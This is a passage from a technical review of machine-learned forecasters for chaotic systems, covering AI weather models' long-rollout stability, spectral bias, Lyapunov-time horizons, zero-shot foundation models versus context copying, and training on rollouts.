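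The LSTM appears to damp errors at true states, yet it amplifies them in rollout. Biswas attributes this to the LSTM's large one-step errors, which carry the rollout into regions where the model expands errors. That is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the Jacobian covers only the current input, so it misses errors that reach later steps through the LSTM's memory. Second, if the Jacobian is non-normal, errors can grow over several steps even though its spectral radius is below 1. Computing the full Jacobian, including the memory, at the states the rollout visits would help to decide between these explanations.

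### Spectral bias and the small scales

A field such as wind or temperature contains patterns of many sizes, and neural networks learn the large ones first. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) demonstrates this spectral bias with a four-layer network trained on a sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude. The shortest wave, which had 15 periods in the interval, took 158 times as many training iterations to learn as the longest, which had one period. Theory predicts that training time grows roughly as the square of the wavenumber, which would give a factor of 225.

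Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, made spectral bias the "universal" cause of instability in learned models of turbulent flow. They begin with a derivation from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. In a network with one hidden layer and tanh activations, the error at wavenumber k contributes to the training gradient of a weight w roughly in proportion to

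A(k) exp(−π|k| / 2|w|)

where A(k) is the amplitude of the remaining error at that wavenumber. For short waves both factors are small, because the field has little energy there to begin with. In one of their test systems, the longest waves had about a million times the power of the shortest. Once the network has learned the long waves, the gradient almost vanishes and the short waves remain wrong.

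In a turbulent flow, scales interact, so the error in the short waves spreads to longer ones during the rollout. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the rollout blows up if the large scales end up with too much energy, and stays bounded but becomes unphysical if they end up with too little. They found blow-ups in FourCastNet, GraphCast and the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather, and unrealistic long-term averages in the 6- and 24-hour versions of Pangu-Weather. They also trained a small convolutional network on a simplified two-layer atmosphere without poles, because some researchers had blamed the instability on the poles, where the lines of a latitude–longitude grid crowd together. This network's rollouts also became unphysical.

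Their own results weaken the claim of a universal cause. GraphCast's spectral error stayed constant during the rollout, and they concede that its instability might have another cause. When they trained their small network with an added penalty for short-wave errors, the spectrum was correct for a single step, but the rollout error grew faster than without the penalty. Only a combination of remedies, including repeated corrections of the spectrum during the rollout, kept the model stable. Few outcomes could contradict the account, because it allows short waves to have too much or too little energy and the rollout to either blow up or become too smooth.

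### Do errors outpace the Lyapunov exponent?

In April 2026, Duraisamy reported that rollout errors on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation grew faster than the leading Lyapunov exponent implies, "typically by a factor of a few", for every architecture and training configuration tested. Duraisamy concluded that the model or its discretisation adds to the growth. The detailed results are for a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field partly as a sum of waves. Duraisamy trained it on single steps, ran it from three test states and compared the energy in each band of wavenumbers with the true energy. The table gives the range of the three rollouts' average relative errors.

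| Wavenumbers | Relative error in energy |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.20–0.53 |
| 6–15 | 0.07–0.28 |
| 16–31 | 0.38–1.1 |
| 32–47 | 0.40–1.3 |
| 48–63 | 2,500–8,400 |
| 64–95 | 4 × 10⁷–1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 96–128 | 9 × 10⁷–1.9 × 10⁸ |

The values are enormous because the true equation damps the shortest waves almost to nothing, while the network leaves a small, constant amount of energy in them. That energy may still be tiny in absolute terms. The table shows that the network represents short waves badly, but not that these waves cause the error at large scales.

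Rollout errors can also grow a few times faster than the Lyapunov exponent when the model's Jacobian is correct. If equal one-step errors add up as they grow, the rollout error is proportional to exp(λt) − 1, and its growth rate at time t is λ/(1 − exp(−λt)). This rate is 2.5λ after half a Lyapunov time, 1.6λ after one and 1.05λ after three. The equation also stretches errors quickly at first. In Nayanananda and Xie's samples for L = 22, the fastest-growing small error typically increased 13-fold in half a Lyapunov time, which is five times the long-run rate. Faster growth is therefore evidence of instability in the model only if it lasts for several Lyapunov times or exceeds the growth in a solver disturbed by equal one-step errors. Duraisamy reports neither comparison.

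Nayanananda and Xie measured the learned exponents directly, which avoids the problem. They followed infinitesimal displacements along neural ODE rollouts of 200 Lyapunov times. On Lorenz-63, they trained 110 models with 22 schedules for the length of the training rollouts. The true exponent is 0.907, and the average error ranged from 0.011 to 0.023 across schedules. An error of 0.023 changes a horizon of five Lyapunov times by only about 0.13 Lyapunov times, so nearly all the exponential growth in these models comes from the Lorenz system. On Lorenz-96, where the true exponent is 1.71, the errors were 0.07 to 0.14 for all but one schedule.

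Ten further Lorenz-63 models, trained on fixed windows of one or two Lyapunov times, settled on a different attractor. Their average errors in the exponent were 1.24 to 1.62, larger than the exponent itself. A model therefore does not always learn an accurate exponent, even for a system with three variables.

A learned model can have an approximately correct Lyapunov exponent and still blow up, as the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models did. Nayanananda and Xie ran three rollouts from each of 65 models and counted a rollout as failed once a value exceeded five times the largest true amplitude. All 195 failed, after 3 to 66 Lyapunov times, with a median of 16. The paper's text gives exponent errors of 0.006 to 0.021 before failure, but a summary table gives 0.222 as the upper value. The true exponent is 0.054, so even the smaller range means errors of 11% to 39%. That range also covers only rollouts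 that lasted long enough to yield an estimate.

Each model's three rollouts started from different states, but their failure times typically lay within 1.6 Lyapunov times of each other. If each rollout had failed by chance at a constant rate, the typical spread would have been more than 20 Lyapunov times. Three starts per model are few, but the pattern suggests a deviation that grows steadily wherever the rollout begins, like r in the logistic example. The deviation may be in the average of u over the ring. The true dynamics never change this average, because every term on the right-hand side of the equation is a derivative in space. If a network shifted the average slightly at each step, the shifts would accumulate, and training data with a constant average give no information about how to respond to them.

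### Eight weather models over two years

In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight global models for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. If the atmosphere's Lyapunov exponent is 0.2 to 0.4 per day, the range Duraisamy gives, two years is 150 to 290 Lyapunov times. No model can follow the real weather for that long, so the test is whether the rollout still looks like a possible atmosphere.

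Lehmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially over a 30-day window and leaves the historical range. A forecast loses seasonality when it departs further from the climate average than ERA5 does when shifted by 30 days. It has excess small-scale energy when, for over 30 days, its energy at wavelengths below 400 km is higher than ERA5 showed at any time from 1990 to 2019.

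The table gives the number of days to each failure for rollouts that began on 1 January 2024 (2023 for FuXi). The geopotential column describes the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, and all other figures are for temperature two metres above the ground.

| Model | Architecture | Blow-up, temperature | Blow-up, geopotential | Loss of seasons | Small-scale excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | transformer | none | none | none | none |
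| SFNO | spherical Fourier operator | none | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | convolutional, recurrent | none | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather (6-hour) | transformer | none | none | 126 | none |
| GraphCast | graph network | 370 | 326 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | graph transformer | 268 | 21 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | Fourier operator | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | transformer | 5 | 158 | 109 | 12 |

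Results were similar from other starting dates. Over ten dates, temperature blew up after an average of 6 days in FourCastNet and 305 in GraphCast, while Aurora never blew up in any of the nine variables examined. Aurora was weakest at 100 hPa, near the top of the modelled atmosphere, where humidity lost its seasonal cycle after 161 days in the rollout from 2024. SFNO was slightly less robust, and its temperature at that level blew up from some dates. Having more parameters did not guarantee stability. FuXi has 4.7 billion and DLESyM has 3.5 million, though DLESyM also works on a much coarser grid.

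Blow-ups often began locally. In AIFS, the geopotential reached impossible values at the poles but stayed realistic elsewhere. These failures don't show up in global averages, so a model's averages can still follow the seasonal cycle while part of its field diverges.

### How the models respond to noise

To test how the models respond to small errors, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise, as large as each variable's standard deviation, to the starting fields and compared the result with the undisturbed rollout. In Aurora and SFNO, the difference first shrank as the model removed the noise. It then rose as the two rollouts developed different weather and finally levelled off, as expected in a chaotic system. Pangu-Weather also removed much of the noise but settled into unrealistic fields. In GraphCast, the difference grew exponentially from early on, and AIFS gave mixed results.

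With noise ten times as strong, SFNO diverged, but Aurora still recovered. Aurora even turned a picture of a cat into realistic weather within about 50 steps. No training state resembles that picture, so Aurora must have learned to contract towards the attractor from far away, although nothing in the training data required it.

Aurora responded very differently to changes in its fixed inputs. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the maps of land, soil and terrain with noise, the rollout degenerated, but a smaller version of Aurora trained without these maps was stable. The maps are the same in every training example, so the data do not determine how a model should respond when they change. Spurious Lyapunov exponents also arise because the data leave part of a model's response undetermined.

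The date input also had a strong effect. Given a January atmosphere and a June date, Aurora and AIFS moved to June conditions within days. With the date held constant, the seasons disappeared. Pangu-Weather receives no date, which probably explains why it lost its seasons without blowing up. Aurora and SFNO do not simply replay the training record, since their states were never much closer to the most similar day in it than to the second most similar.

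### Small changes in loss, large changes in rollout

Lehmann and colleagues then trained small versions of Aurora (113 million parameters) and SFNO (97 million) and changed one feature at a time. One such feature was the skip connections, which carry information past some of the network's layers. Removing them worsened the one-step validation loss by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, but the seasonal cycle in two-metre temperature disappeared after 8 days in Aurora and 78 days in SFNO. The unmodified versions kept it for the full four years of the test. An 11% larger one-step error should shorten a forecast by only 0.1 Lyapunov times under the horizon formula, so the one-step loss barely reflects the problem that appeared in the rollout.

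GraphCast and AIFS predict the change from one state to the next, whereas Aurora predicts the next state itself. When the small Aurora was trained to predict the change instead, its temperature forecast blew up after 72 days. But training SFNO to predict the change made it more accurate, both at short range and in its seasonal cycle.

Many other features made no difference to Aurora's stability, including the size of its attention windows, the type of normalisation and the number of atmospheric levels. Removing the date left the rollout stable but without seasons. Cutting the network to 21 million parameters also removed the realistic seasonal cycle. Versions with grids of 0.25° or 1.5° and steps of 6 or 24 hours all remained stable, so a fine grid or a short step does not by itself cause a blow-up. Stopping training early does not by itself cause one either, since none of the successive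 checkpoints of the unmodified small models blew up.

### How well spectral bias explains the failures

Some of these results support the account by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first at short wavelengths and then spread to medium ones. GraphCast's temperature field had too much small-scale energy after 37 days, almost a year before it blew up.

But excess small-scale energy does not always make a rollout unstable. The 500 hPa geopotential had too much small-scale energy after 142 days in SFNO and 14 days in DLESyM, but the excess stayed at small scales and neither rollout from 2024 blew up. The small Aurora models with a 0.25° grid also gradually gained too much small-scale energy but remained stable for four years.

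SFNO provides a more direct test. Other researchers had attributed its stability to an internal grid that removes the shortest waves. Lehmann and colleagues doubled that grid's resolution in each direction, to the finest the data allow, and the model still did not blow up. Only humidity at 500 hPa lost its seasonal cycle.

The experiment with Aurora's training target is the hardest to reconcile with a universal cause. Both versions have the same architecture and data, and presumably a similar preference for large scales, but only the version that predicts the change in state blew up. Spectral bias may even have helped the other version, which predicts the whole next state. Such a network has to produce every detail of that state, so if it is poor at small scales, it leaves out much of the small-scale noise in its input. A network that predicts only the change passes this noise on unless it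 has learned to subtract it. Its one-step Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the predicted change, so any damping has to come from the second term.

This explanation does not cover SFNO, which remained stable with either target. SFNO's skip connection from input to output gives even the original version a direct path for small-scale noise, so it must remove the noise in some other way. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that predicting the change may explain the blow-ups of GraphCast and AIFS, but they did not retrain either model to test this.

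## How long learned models follow the true trajectory

A model's accuracy can be estimated from its measured forecast horizon. If a forecast stays within 0.3 standard deviations of the truth for T Lyapunov times, the horizon formula gives an effective starting error of about 0.3 exp(−T). This effective error, e₀ + cε, combines the initial error with the one-step errors. Applying this conversion to published horizons shows which are plausible.

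### Gilpin's benchmark of 135 systems

In the 2023 benchmark, Gilpin fitted 24 forecasting methods separately to each of 135 chaotic systems, most with three or four variables. Each model was trained on 1,000 simulated points, which covered ten typical oscillations, or 11 Lyapunov times on average. Gilpin used two further oscillations to tune a single setting, usually the number of past values the model takes as input, then refitted the model to the start of a new trajectory and used it to forecast the next 50 oscillations.

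The best models stayed accurate for 14 ± 2 Lyapunov times on average. They were general-purpose networks with no built-in knowledge of dynamical systems: transformers, long short-term memory networks, and NBEATS and NHiTS, which are stacks of fully connected layers. In one example, NBEATS followed the Mackey–Glass equation for about 22 Lyapunov times. The table compares these results with the horizons Gilpin gives for earlier periods and includes the accuracy each horizon implies.

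| Result | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Growth of a small error | Implied effective starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the Santa Fe forecasting competition, 1991 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Typical before large machine-learning models | 5 | 150 | 0.002 |
| Single systems, shortly before 2023 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Best models, average over 135 systems | 14 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NBEATS on Mackey–Glass | 22 | 3.6 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

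The horizons in the last two rows require very high accuracy from a network trained on 1,000 points. The benchmark has about 91 points per Lyapunov time, so a horizon of 14 Lyapunov times requires a one-step error of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ if successive errors add up, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ if they are independent. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which have a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That error alone limits even a solver of the exact Lorenz equations to about 12 Lyapunov times.

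Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the score, which is a running average of the percentage error. This average can take twice as long to reach its limit of 50 as the forecast takes to fail. If it did so here, the typical forecast stopped following the true trajectory after about 7 Lyapunov times, which implies an effective starting error of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The scaling law for iterated forecasts gives a similar figure, limiting a locally linear fit to about 6.3 Lyapunov times with 1,000 points and an attractor dimension of 2.19, the average for Gilpin's systems. NBEATS is also piecewise linear because of its activation function, but it fits all its pieces together, so it might do somewhat better than a local fit. A horizon of about 7 Lyapunov times would still be a large improvement on results from the 1990s.

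Gilpin says the Mackey–Glass forecast did not lose track of the "global phase", which is a weaker requirement than staying within 0.3 standard deviations. Gilpin also notes that the examples with horizons above 20 come from especially predictable systems.

A model can follow the true trajectory for a very long time if it can represent the system's equations exactly, as the polynomial models of Schötz and Boers can. Nonlinear vector autoregression, one of Gilpin's methods, has a similar advantage because it includes products of past values and most of the 135 systems have quadratic equations. It trained in about a hundredth of the time the large networks needed and did well with short records. But as the records grew longer, its error and that of neural ODEs levelled off above the error of the large networks. NBEATS was accurate with both short and long records.

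Some methods failed for reasons unrelated to chaos. Plain recurrent networks and temporal convolutional networks became unstable, and their forecasts left the attractor. Methods that allow for a trend fitted a small drift to the training data and extrapolated it in a straight line, which also took their forecasts off the attractor.

### Why the exponent hardly predicts the horizon

Gilpin found only a weak correlation between a model's error on a system and that system's Lyapunov exponent, and it disappeared at long lead times. Gilpin suggests that the models may not yet be accurate enough for the exponent to limit them, or that other properties of a system also affect how predictable it is.

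The result is consistent with exponential error growth because Gilpin measures lead times in Lyapunov times, which already account for the exponent. Suppose two systems have exponents of 0.1 and 1, and the model of each has an effective starting error of 0.001. Both forecasts reach an error of 0.3 after 5.7 Lyapunov times, which is 57 time units in the first system and 5.7 in the second. The exponent determines the horizon in time units, but it affects the horizon in Lyapunov times only indirectly, through the number of steps in a Lyapunov time and how hard the map is to learn. At long lead times, any remaining correlation disappears because the error saturates at about the same level whatever the exponent.

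Variation between systems must then come mainly from the effective starting error. The large networks tended to do poorly on the same systems, especially at longer lead times. Echo state networks and neural ODEs did poorly on different systems. How accurately a model learns a map thus depends on both the system and the type of model, and a single number such as the exponent does not describe either.

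Evidence against exponential growth would have to come from within individual systems, not from a correlation across them. One example would be an error curve that keeps rising more slowly than the Lyapunov exponent implies while the error is still small.

### Forecasting systems that the model has never seen

Each of Gilpin's models learned one system and then forecast that same system. More recent models train on many systems and then have the harder task of forecasting an unfamiliar one from a short stretch of its data, called the context, without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting, and they call large models trained for it foundation models.

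In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) built a training set of about 20,000 chaotic systems from 129 known ones. They changed the parameters of two systems at random, let one drive the other, and kept the combination only if it passed several tests for chaos. Their network, Panda, has 21 million parameters. It cuts each series into patches of 16 points and compares patches across time and across variables. To test the network on new systems, Lai and colleagues set aside 20 of the original systems and all their descendants, about 9,300 in total. Panda's forecasts over 128 steps were more accurate than those of several general-purpose time-series models and of DynaMix, a much smaller network trained on chaotic and periodic systems.

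Lai and colleagues trained eight versions of Panda on the same number of data points, ranging from 128 trajectories of each of 156 systems to one trajectory of each of 20,000. The error on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose, even though each system contributed fewer trajectories. Additional trajectories from one system give the network more detail about that system's attractor but no examples of other attractors.

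*ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same training and test systems for a network that processes a series at several time resolutions. The network's symmetric percentage error averaged 68.9 over 128 steps, similar to Panda's. Gilpin's benchmark ends a forecast when this error reaches 50, and the best fitted models there stayed below 50 for the equivalent of about 1,260 steps. The comparison is rough because the two test sets may be sampled at different rates, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in steps.

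Liu and colleagues also varied the forcing of Lorenz-96 from 14 to 62. Error increased with forcing for both networks, but faster for Panda. The researchers attribute this difference to the wider range of time scales at strong forcing, which their network was designed to handle. Stronger forcing also makes the system more chaotic, so a fixed number of steps covers more Lyapunov times. That could explain why both networks became less accurate, but not why Panda's error increased faster.

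Without any training on weather data, ChaosNexus forecast temperatures at weather stations up to five days ahead with an average error below 1 °C. Networks trained on station records had average errors of at least 3 °C. This result is surprising enough to need replication, because the input is a station's own past readings, which contain little information about weather systems that are still far upwind.

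Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) designed DynaMix, a model with only about 10,000 parameters, mainly to reproduce the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, they trained it on 34 systems with three variables. DynaMix combines the predictions of several small recurrent networks, weighting them at each step according to the parts of the context that most resemble the present state. On 54 unseen systems, its errors over ten steps were about as low as those of the strongest competitors, including Panda, whose training set contained variations of the test systems.

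Errors over ten steps are weak evidence of how long a forecast will follow the true trajectory. At 30 points per Lyapunov time, ten steps cover a third of a Lyapunov time, and an error growing at the rate given by the long-run exponent increases by only 40% over that interval.

### Copying from the context

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, measured horizons for unseen systems directly. They also tested a method with no training at all, which they had noticed that Chronos, a general-purpose model with 200 million parameters, often seemed to use. The method, which they call context parroting, has three steps:

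1. Take the last few values of the context, for example the last five.
2. Search the rest of the context for the stretch that matches them most closely.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, and repeat the copied part if the forecast has to run longer.

A rollout of the simplest local model copies from past data. The last few values represent the full state, as Takens's theorem allows, and the forecast repeats the values that followed the nearest recorded state. Farmer and Sidorowich instead fitted a linear map to several neighbouring states.

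Zhang and Gilpin tested copying on the same 135 systems, with 20 starting points for each. All models received 512 points of context and forecast each variable separately. Copying was more accurate than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and the other foundation models they tested, and it needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. The table gives average valid prediction times, in Lyapunov times, for three sampling rates.

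| Points per Lyapunov time | Length of context in Lyapunov times | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM | Time-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 4.70 | 3.93 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 17 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The horizons shorten from top to bottom because the sampling gets finer while the context stays at 512 points. Those points then cover less of the attractor, so the context is less likely to contain a close match to the present state. Comparing models within a row is therefore safer than quoting any of these horizons as a property of the model.

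The effect of noise is consistent with the quality of the match setting the horizon. At 30 points per Lyapunov time, copying lasted 2.17 Lyapunov times with noise of 0.001 standard deviations, 2.10 with noise of 0.01 and 1.04 with noise of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.3, a horizon of 2.17 implies a mismatch of about 0.034 between the present state and its nearest match. Adding independent noise of 0.01 barely increases the total mismatch and gives a predicted horizon of 2.13. Noise of 0.1 is much larger than the original mismatch and gives a predicted horizon of 1.04. Reducing measurement noise below 0.01 standard deviations would therefore hardly lengthen forecasts made by copying.

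A longer context extends the accurate forecast, but slowly. Zhang and Gilpin confirmed that the distance to the nearest match shrinks as N^(−1/D) for N context points on an attractor of dimension D. They estimated the exponent separately for each system, and the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/D. Gilpin, using the same definition of dimension, reports an average of 1.84 for these systems. At that dimension, each doubling of the context adds (ln 2)/1.84, or 0.38, Lyapunov times. Going from 2.15 to 7 Lyapunov times would take a context about 7,500 times as long.

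### Why large models lose to a copy

Zhang and Gilpin found that forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and a faster version of Chronos often flatten towards the average state. For TimesFM and Time-MoE, they attribute this to training on squared error, which favors smooth forecasts. The original Chronos avoids the problem because it treats a series like text. It sorts values into bins and learns the probability of each bin coming next, so it can continue with a realistic oscillation even when it cannot predict the correct one.

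Transformers also learn to copy readily. In language models, researchers have found attention circuits called induction heads, which detect an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Several such circuits together could match and copy a whole stretch of a series. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this copying may explain why language models trained only on text can forecast time series.

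Chronos does more than copy from its context, however. With short contexts it was more accurate than copying, perhaps because it can continue a local trend when the context contains no good match. Its accuracy stopped improving at 512 points, the longest context it accepts, while copying kept improving with longer contexts.

The comparison also handicaps models that use several variables at once. Zhang and Gilpin had models forecast each variable separately, so a model could not use the values of y and z to forecast x. Lai and colleagues found that letting Panda compare variables improved its forecasts significantly. In recordings from networks of electronic oscillators, Panda's advantage over a version of Chronos trained on the same chaotic systems grew with the strength of the coupling.

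### From copying to a one-parameter map

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, arrived at a relative of copying from the opposite direction. They simplified DynaMix piece by piece, checking that its performance survived, until only two parameters remained. The result, DynaBase, reduces to one parameter α if the map must reproduce the context exactly:

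zₙ₊₁ = cₛ₊₁ + α(zₙ − cₛ)

Here zₙ is the current state of the forecast, cₛ is the nearest point in the context, and cₛ₊₁ is the point that followed it. Each step moves the forecast along with the context and multiplies its distance from the context by α. The forecast lands on the context and then copies it if α = 0, and moves parallel to it if α = 1. If α is greater than 1, neighbouring states separate, as they do in a chaotic system.

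Suppose the nearest context point differs from the true state by m in the growing direction. A forecast that copies the context from that point starts with an error of m, which grows to m exp(λt). A forecast with α = 1 starts from the correct state and keeps its distance from the context constant, while the true distance grows, so its error is m(exp(λt) − 1) for as long as it follows the same stretch of context. After a tenth of a Lyapunov time, the copy's error is more than ten times as large. After two Lyapunov times, the errors are 7.4m and 6.4m, and the copy reaches an error of 6.4m only about 0.15 Lyapunov times before the other forecast does. A model can therefore have a much smaller error than another in a ten-step test and still diverge from the true trajectory at almost the same time.

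On the 54 test systems, with 2,000 points of context, DynaBase did as well as or better than much larger models on both ten-step error and long-run statistics. The best value of α depended on the goal. Fitting single steps by least squares mostly gave values below 1, which damp differences between states, while fitting the shape of the attractor gave values close to 1.01. Hemmer and colleagues then fixed α at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, and got forecasts comparable to those from models trained on each test system.

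The formula also shows that, between switches from one context point to the next, the simple model's Jacobian is α times the identity matrix, so the model stretches all directions equally. A model fitted to the system can instead learn from the data which directions stretch and which contract, and use this to correct its distance from the recorded trajectory.

### Fitted models and unseen systems compared

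The next table collects horizons from different kinds of models. The criteria differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System and data | Model | Criterion | Horizon in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63, almost error-free data | Fitted polynomials (Schötz and Boers) | Error of 0.5 | 33–39 |
| 135 systems, 1,000 points each | Best fitted network (Gilpin) | Running percentage error of 50 | 13.9 |
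| 135 systems, 512 points of context | Copying (Zhang and Gilpin) | Valid prediction time | 2.15 |
| 135 systems, 512 points of context | Chronos (Zhang and Gilpin) | Valid prediction time | 1.68 |
| Lorenz-96, 40 variables | Fitted neural ODEs (Nayanananda and Xie) | Error of 0.3 | About 1.4 |

Even if Gilpin's figure of 13.9 corresponds to only about 7 on the stricter scale, the fitted networks lasted about three times as long as copying on the same collection of systems. Their training data covered an average of 11 Lyapunov times per system, less than the 17 covered by the context available for copying at the middle sampling rate.

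The fitted models had more finely sampled data and could fit a smooth map to it. According to the scaling laws for local models, each doubling of the data extends the prediction horizon of a locally linear fit by twice as much as that of a forecast copied from past data. Fitting can also continue until the one-step error is small, whereas a pretrained model has to infer the new system's dynamics in a single pass through the context. Pretraining cannot supply details of an unfamiliar system that are missing from the context.

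A model fitted to one system does not always forecast better than a pretrained one. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained recurrent networks, neural ODEs and echo state networks on the same contexts that they gave to DynaMix, and DynaMix performed about as well without any fitting. Zhang and Gilpin cite their earlier finding that foundation models outperform conventional deep learning when the record is short. A network with thousands of parameters can fit a few hundred points in many ways, and most of these fits forecast poorly elsewhere on the attractor. Pretraining narrows the choice to maps that resemble real dynamics. Fitted models do better once the record is dense enough to determine the map.

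The last row of the table shows that high dimension can outweigh this advantage. The neural ODEs were fitted to Lorenz-96 alone, yet they lost the trajectory sooner than a copy does on a typical three-variable system. The same number of data points lie much farther apart on an attractor with many dimensions, so the one-step error falls more slowly as the record grows.

### Flames, wakes and oscillators

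Physical simulations usually have even more variables. Models fitted to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation can give useful short forecasts. Most of Nayanananda and Xie's models did, but all of their long rollouts eventually blew up.

Lai and colleagues tested Panda on this equation without retraining, although it had been trained only on ordinary differential equations with three variables. It forecast the merging of flame fronts and was more accurate than the other pretrained models. It also outperformed two neural operators trained on the 512 context snapshots, which is very little data for such networks.

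The test was short, however. The context and the 256-step forecast together covered about 19 time units, of which the forecast covered about 6.3. On a ring of length 22, where the Lyapunov time is 17.5, that is 0.36 Lyapunov times. The fastest-growing errors in this equation grow considerably in that time, but the forecast ends well before chaos would make it fail. The result is good evidence that Panda can transfer what it learned to a new kind of system, but it is little help in estimating how long Panda would follow a flame front.

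Panda also did well on a vortex street, the trail of alternating eddies that forms behind a cylinder in a flow. Zhang and Gilpin used a more irregular vortex street in their own comparison and summarised it by its largest spatial patterns. They also used heart recordings, 28 coupled electronic circuits and a simulation of 23 coupled Kuramoto oscillators, each of which shifts its phase in response to the others. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps.

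| System | Copying | Chronos | Moirai | Time-MoE | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex street | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.394 | 0.505 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.777 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.425 |
| Kuramoto oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

On the vortex street, errors varied by about 0.2 from one forecast to another, so the small differences between copying, Chronos, Moirai and Time-MoE are not meaningful. All four had large errors compared with those on the other simulated system.

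The Kuramoto oscillators show how much easier forecasting becomes when a system nearly repeats itself. TimesFM's error of 0.624 on the same task shows that the signals changed substantially within 50 steps. Copying could reach an error of 0.004 only because the context contained an almost identical stretch that continued in almost the same way. If a system is periodic, a copy of one full cycle stays accurate indefinitely, apart from any small mismatch in timing. In a chaotic system, a copy of even an excellent match stays accurate for only a few Lyapunov times, since a mismatch of 0.004 would grow to 0.3 after 4.3 of them.

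## Training methods that aim to slow error growth

A training method can reduce a model's one-step errors, remove error growth that comes from the model rather than the system, or prepare the model for the slightly wrong states it receives during a rollout. No method can remove the growth due to chaos, because a model that reproduces a chaotic system also reproduces its Lyapunov exponent. How much a method can help therefore depends on where the rollout error comes from.

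### Measuring the growth that the model adds

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, measured this for small networks that emulate one-dimensional chaotic equations. For each network they compared the actual rollout error eₙ with a second error, pₙ. It follows the usual error recursion with the network's own one-step errors dₙ, but with the true solver's Jacobian J:

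pₙ₊₁ = J(xₙ)pₙ + dₙ₊₁,  p₀ = 0

This is the error of an imaginary model that makes the same one-step errors and then passes them on exactly as the true system would. The amplification ratio is

ρ = |eₙ| / |pₙ|

evaluated after one Lyapunov time, before the error saturates. If ρ is close to 1, the one-step errors and the system's chaos explain the whole rollout error, and only a more accurate step can improve the forecast. If ρ is 10, a correct Jacobian would make the error ten times smaller.

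For a generalised Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, pₙ after one Lyapunov time was 0.07 for a residual network and 0.13 for a plain convolutional one, so their one-step errors mattered about equally. The residual network's actual error was also about 0.07, but the convolutional network's was 0.84. In a more extreme case, a network with a one-step error of 0.4% had an error above 0.5 within four steps. Four such errors add up to 1.6%, and four steps were only 0.07 Lyapunov times, so chaos contributed almost nothing to this failure.

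Across 21 combinations of equation, architecture and size, ρ ranged from 0.48 to 40. The values below 1 came from Fourier neural operators, which damped their own errors more than the true system would.

### Training on rollouts, and why the gradients explode

A direct way to improve rollouts is to train on them. The program starts the model from a true state, runs it for m steps on its own output, and penalises the error at every step:

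loss = γ₁|x̂₁ − x₁|² + γ₂|x̂₂ − x₂|² + … + γₘ|x̂ₘ − xₘ|²

The weights γ usually decrease from step to step, so that later errors count for less. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik, 2025) points out that computation and memory both increase in proportion to the number of steps m, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step.

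On a chaotic system there is a more serious problem. Let sₙ be the derivative of the predicted state x̂ₙ with respect to one of the model's parameters. The parameter affects x̂ₙ₊₁ directly, through the latest step, and indirectly, through x̂ₙ. By the chain rule,

sₙ₊₁ = Ĵ(x̂ₙ)sₙ + gₙ₊₁

where gₙ₊₁ is the direct effect. This is the error recursion again, with gₙ₊₁ in place of the one-step error, so the solution is the same kind of sum over products of Jacobians:

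sₙ = Σₖ (Ĵₙ₋₁ ⋯ Ĵₖ)gₖ

If the model is chaotic, these products grow at the rate of its Lyapunov exponent. The gradient of the squared error at step n is 2eₙ·sₙ. Both factors grow exponentially, so the gradient typically grows at twice that rate until the error saturates, increasing by a factor of about 7 over one Lyapunov time and 22,000 over five Lyapunov times.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that the gradients of common types of recurrent network stay bounded if the network settles on a stable point or cycle, but diverge along almost every trajectory that approaches a chaotic attractor. The gates of an LSTM do not prevent this divergence. Some architectures guarantee bounded gradients, but only by excluding positive Lyapunov exponents, so they cannot reproduce chaos.

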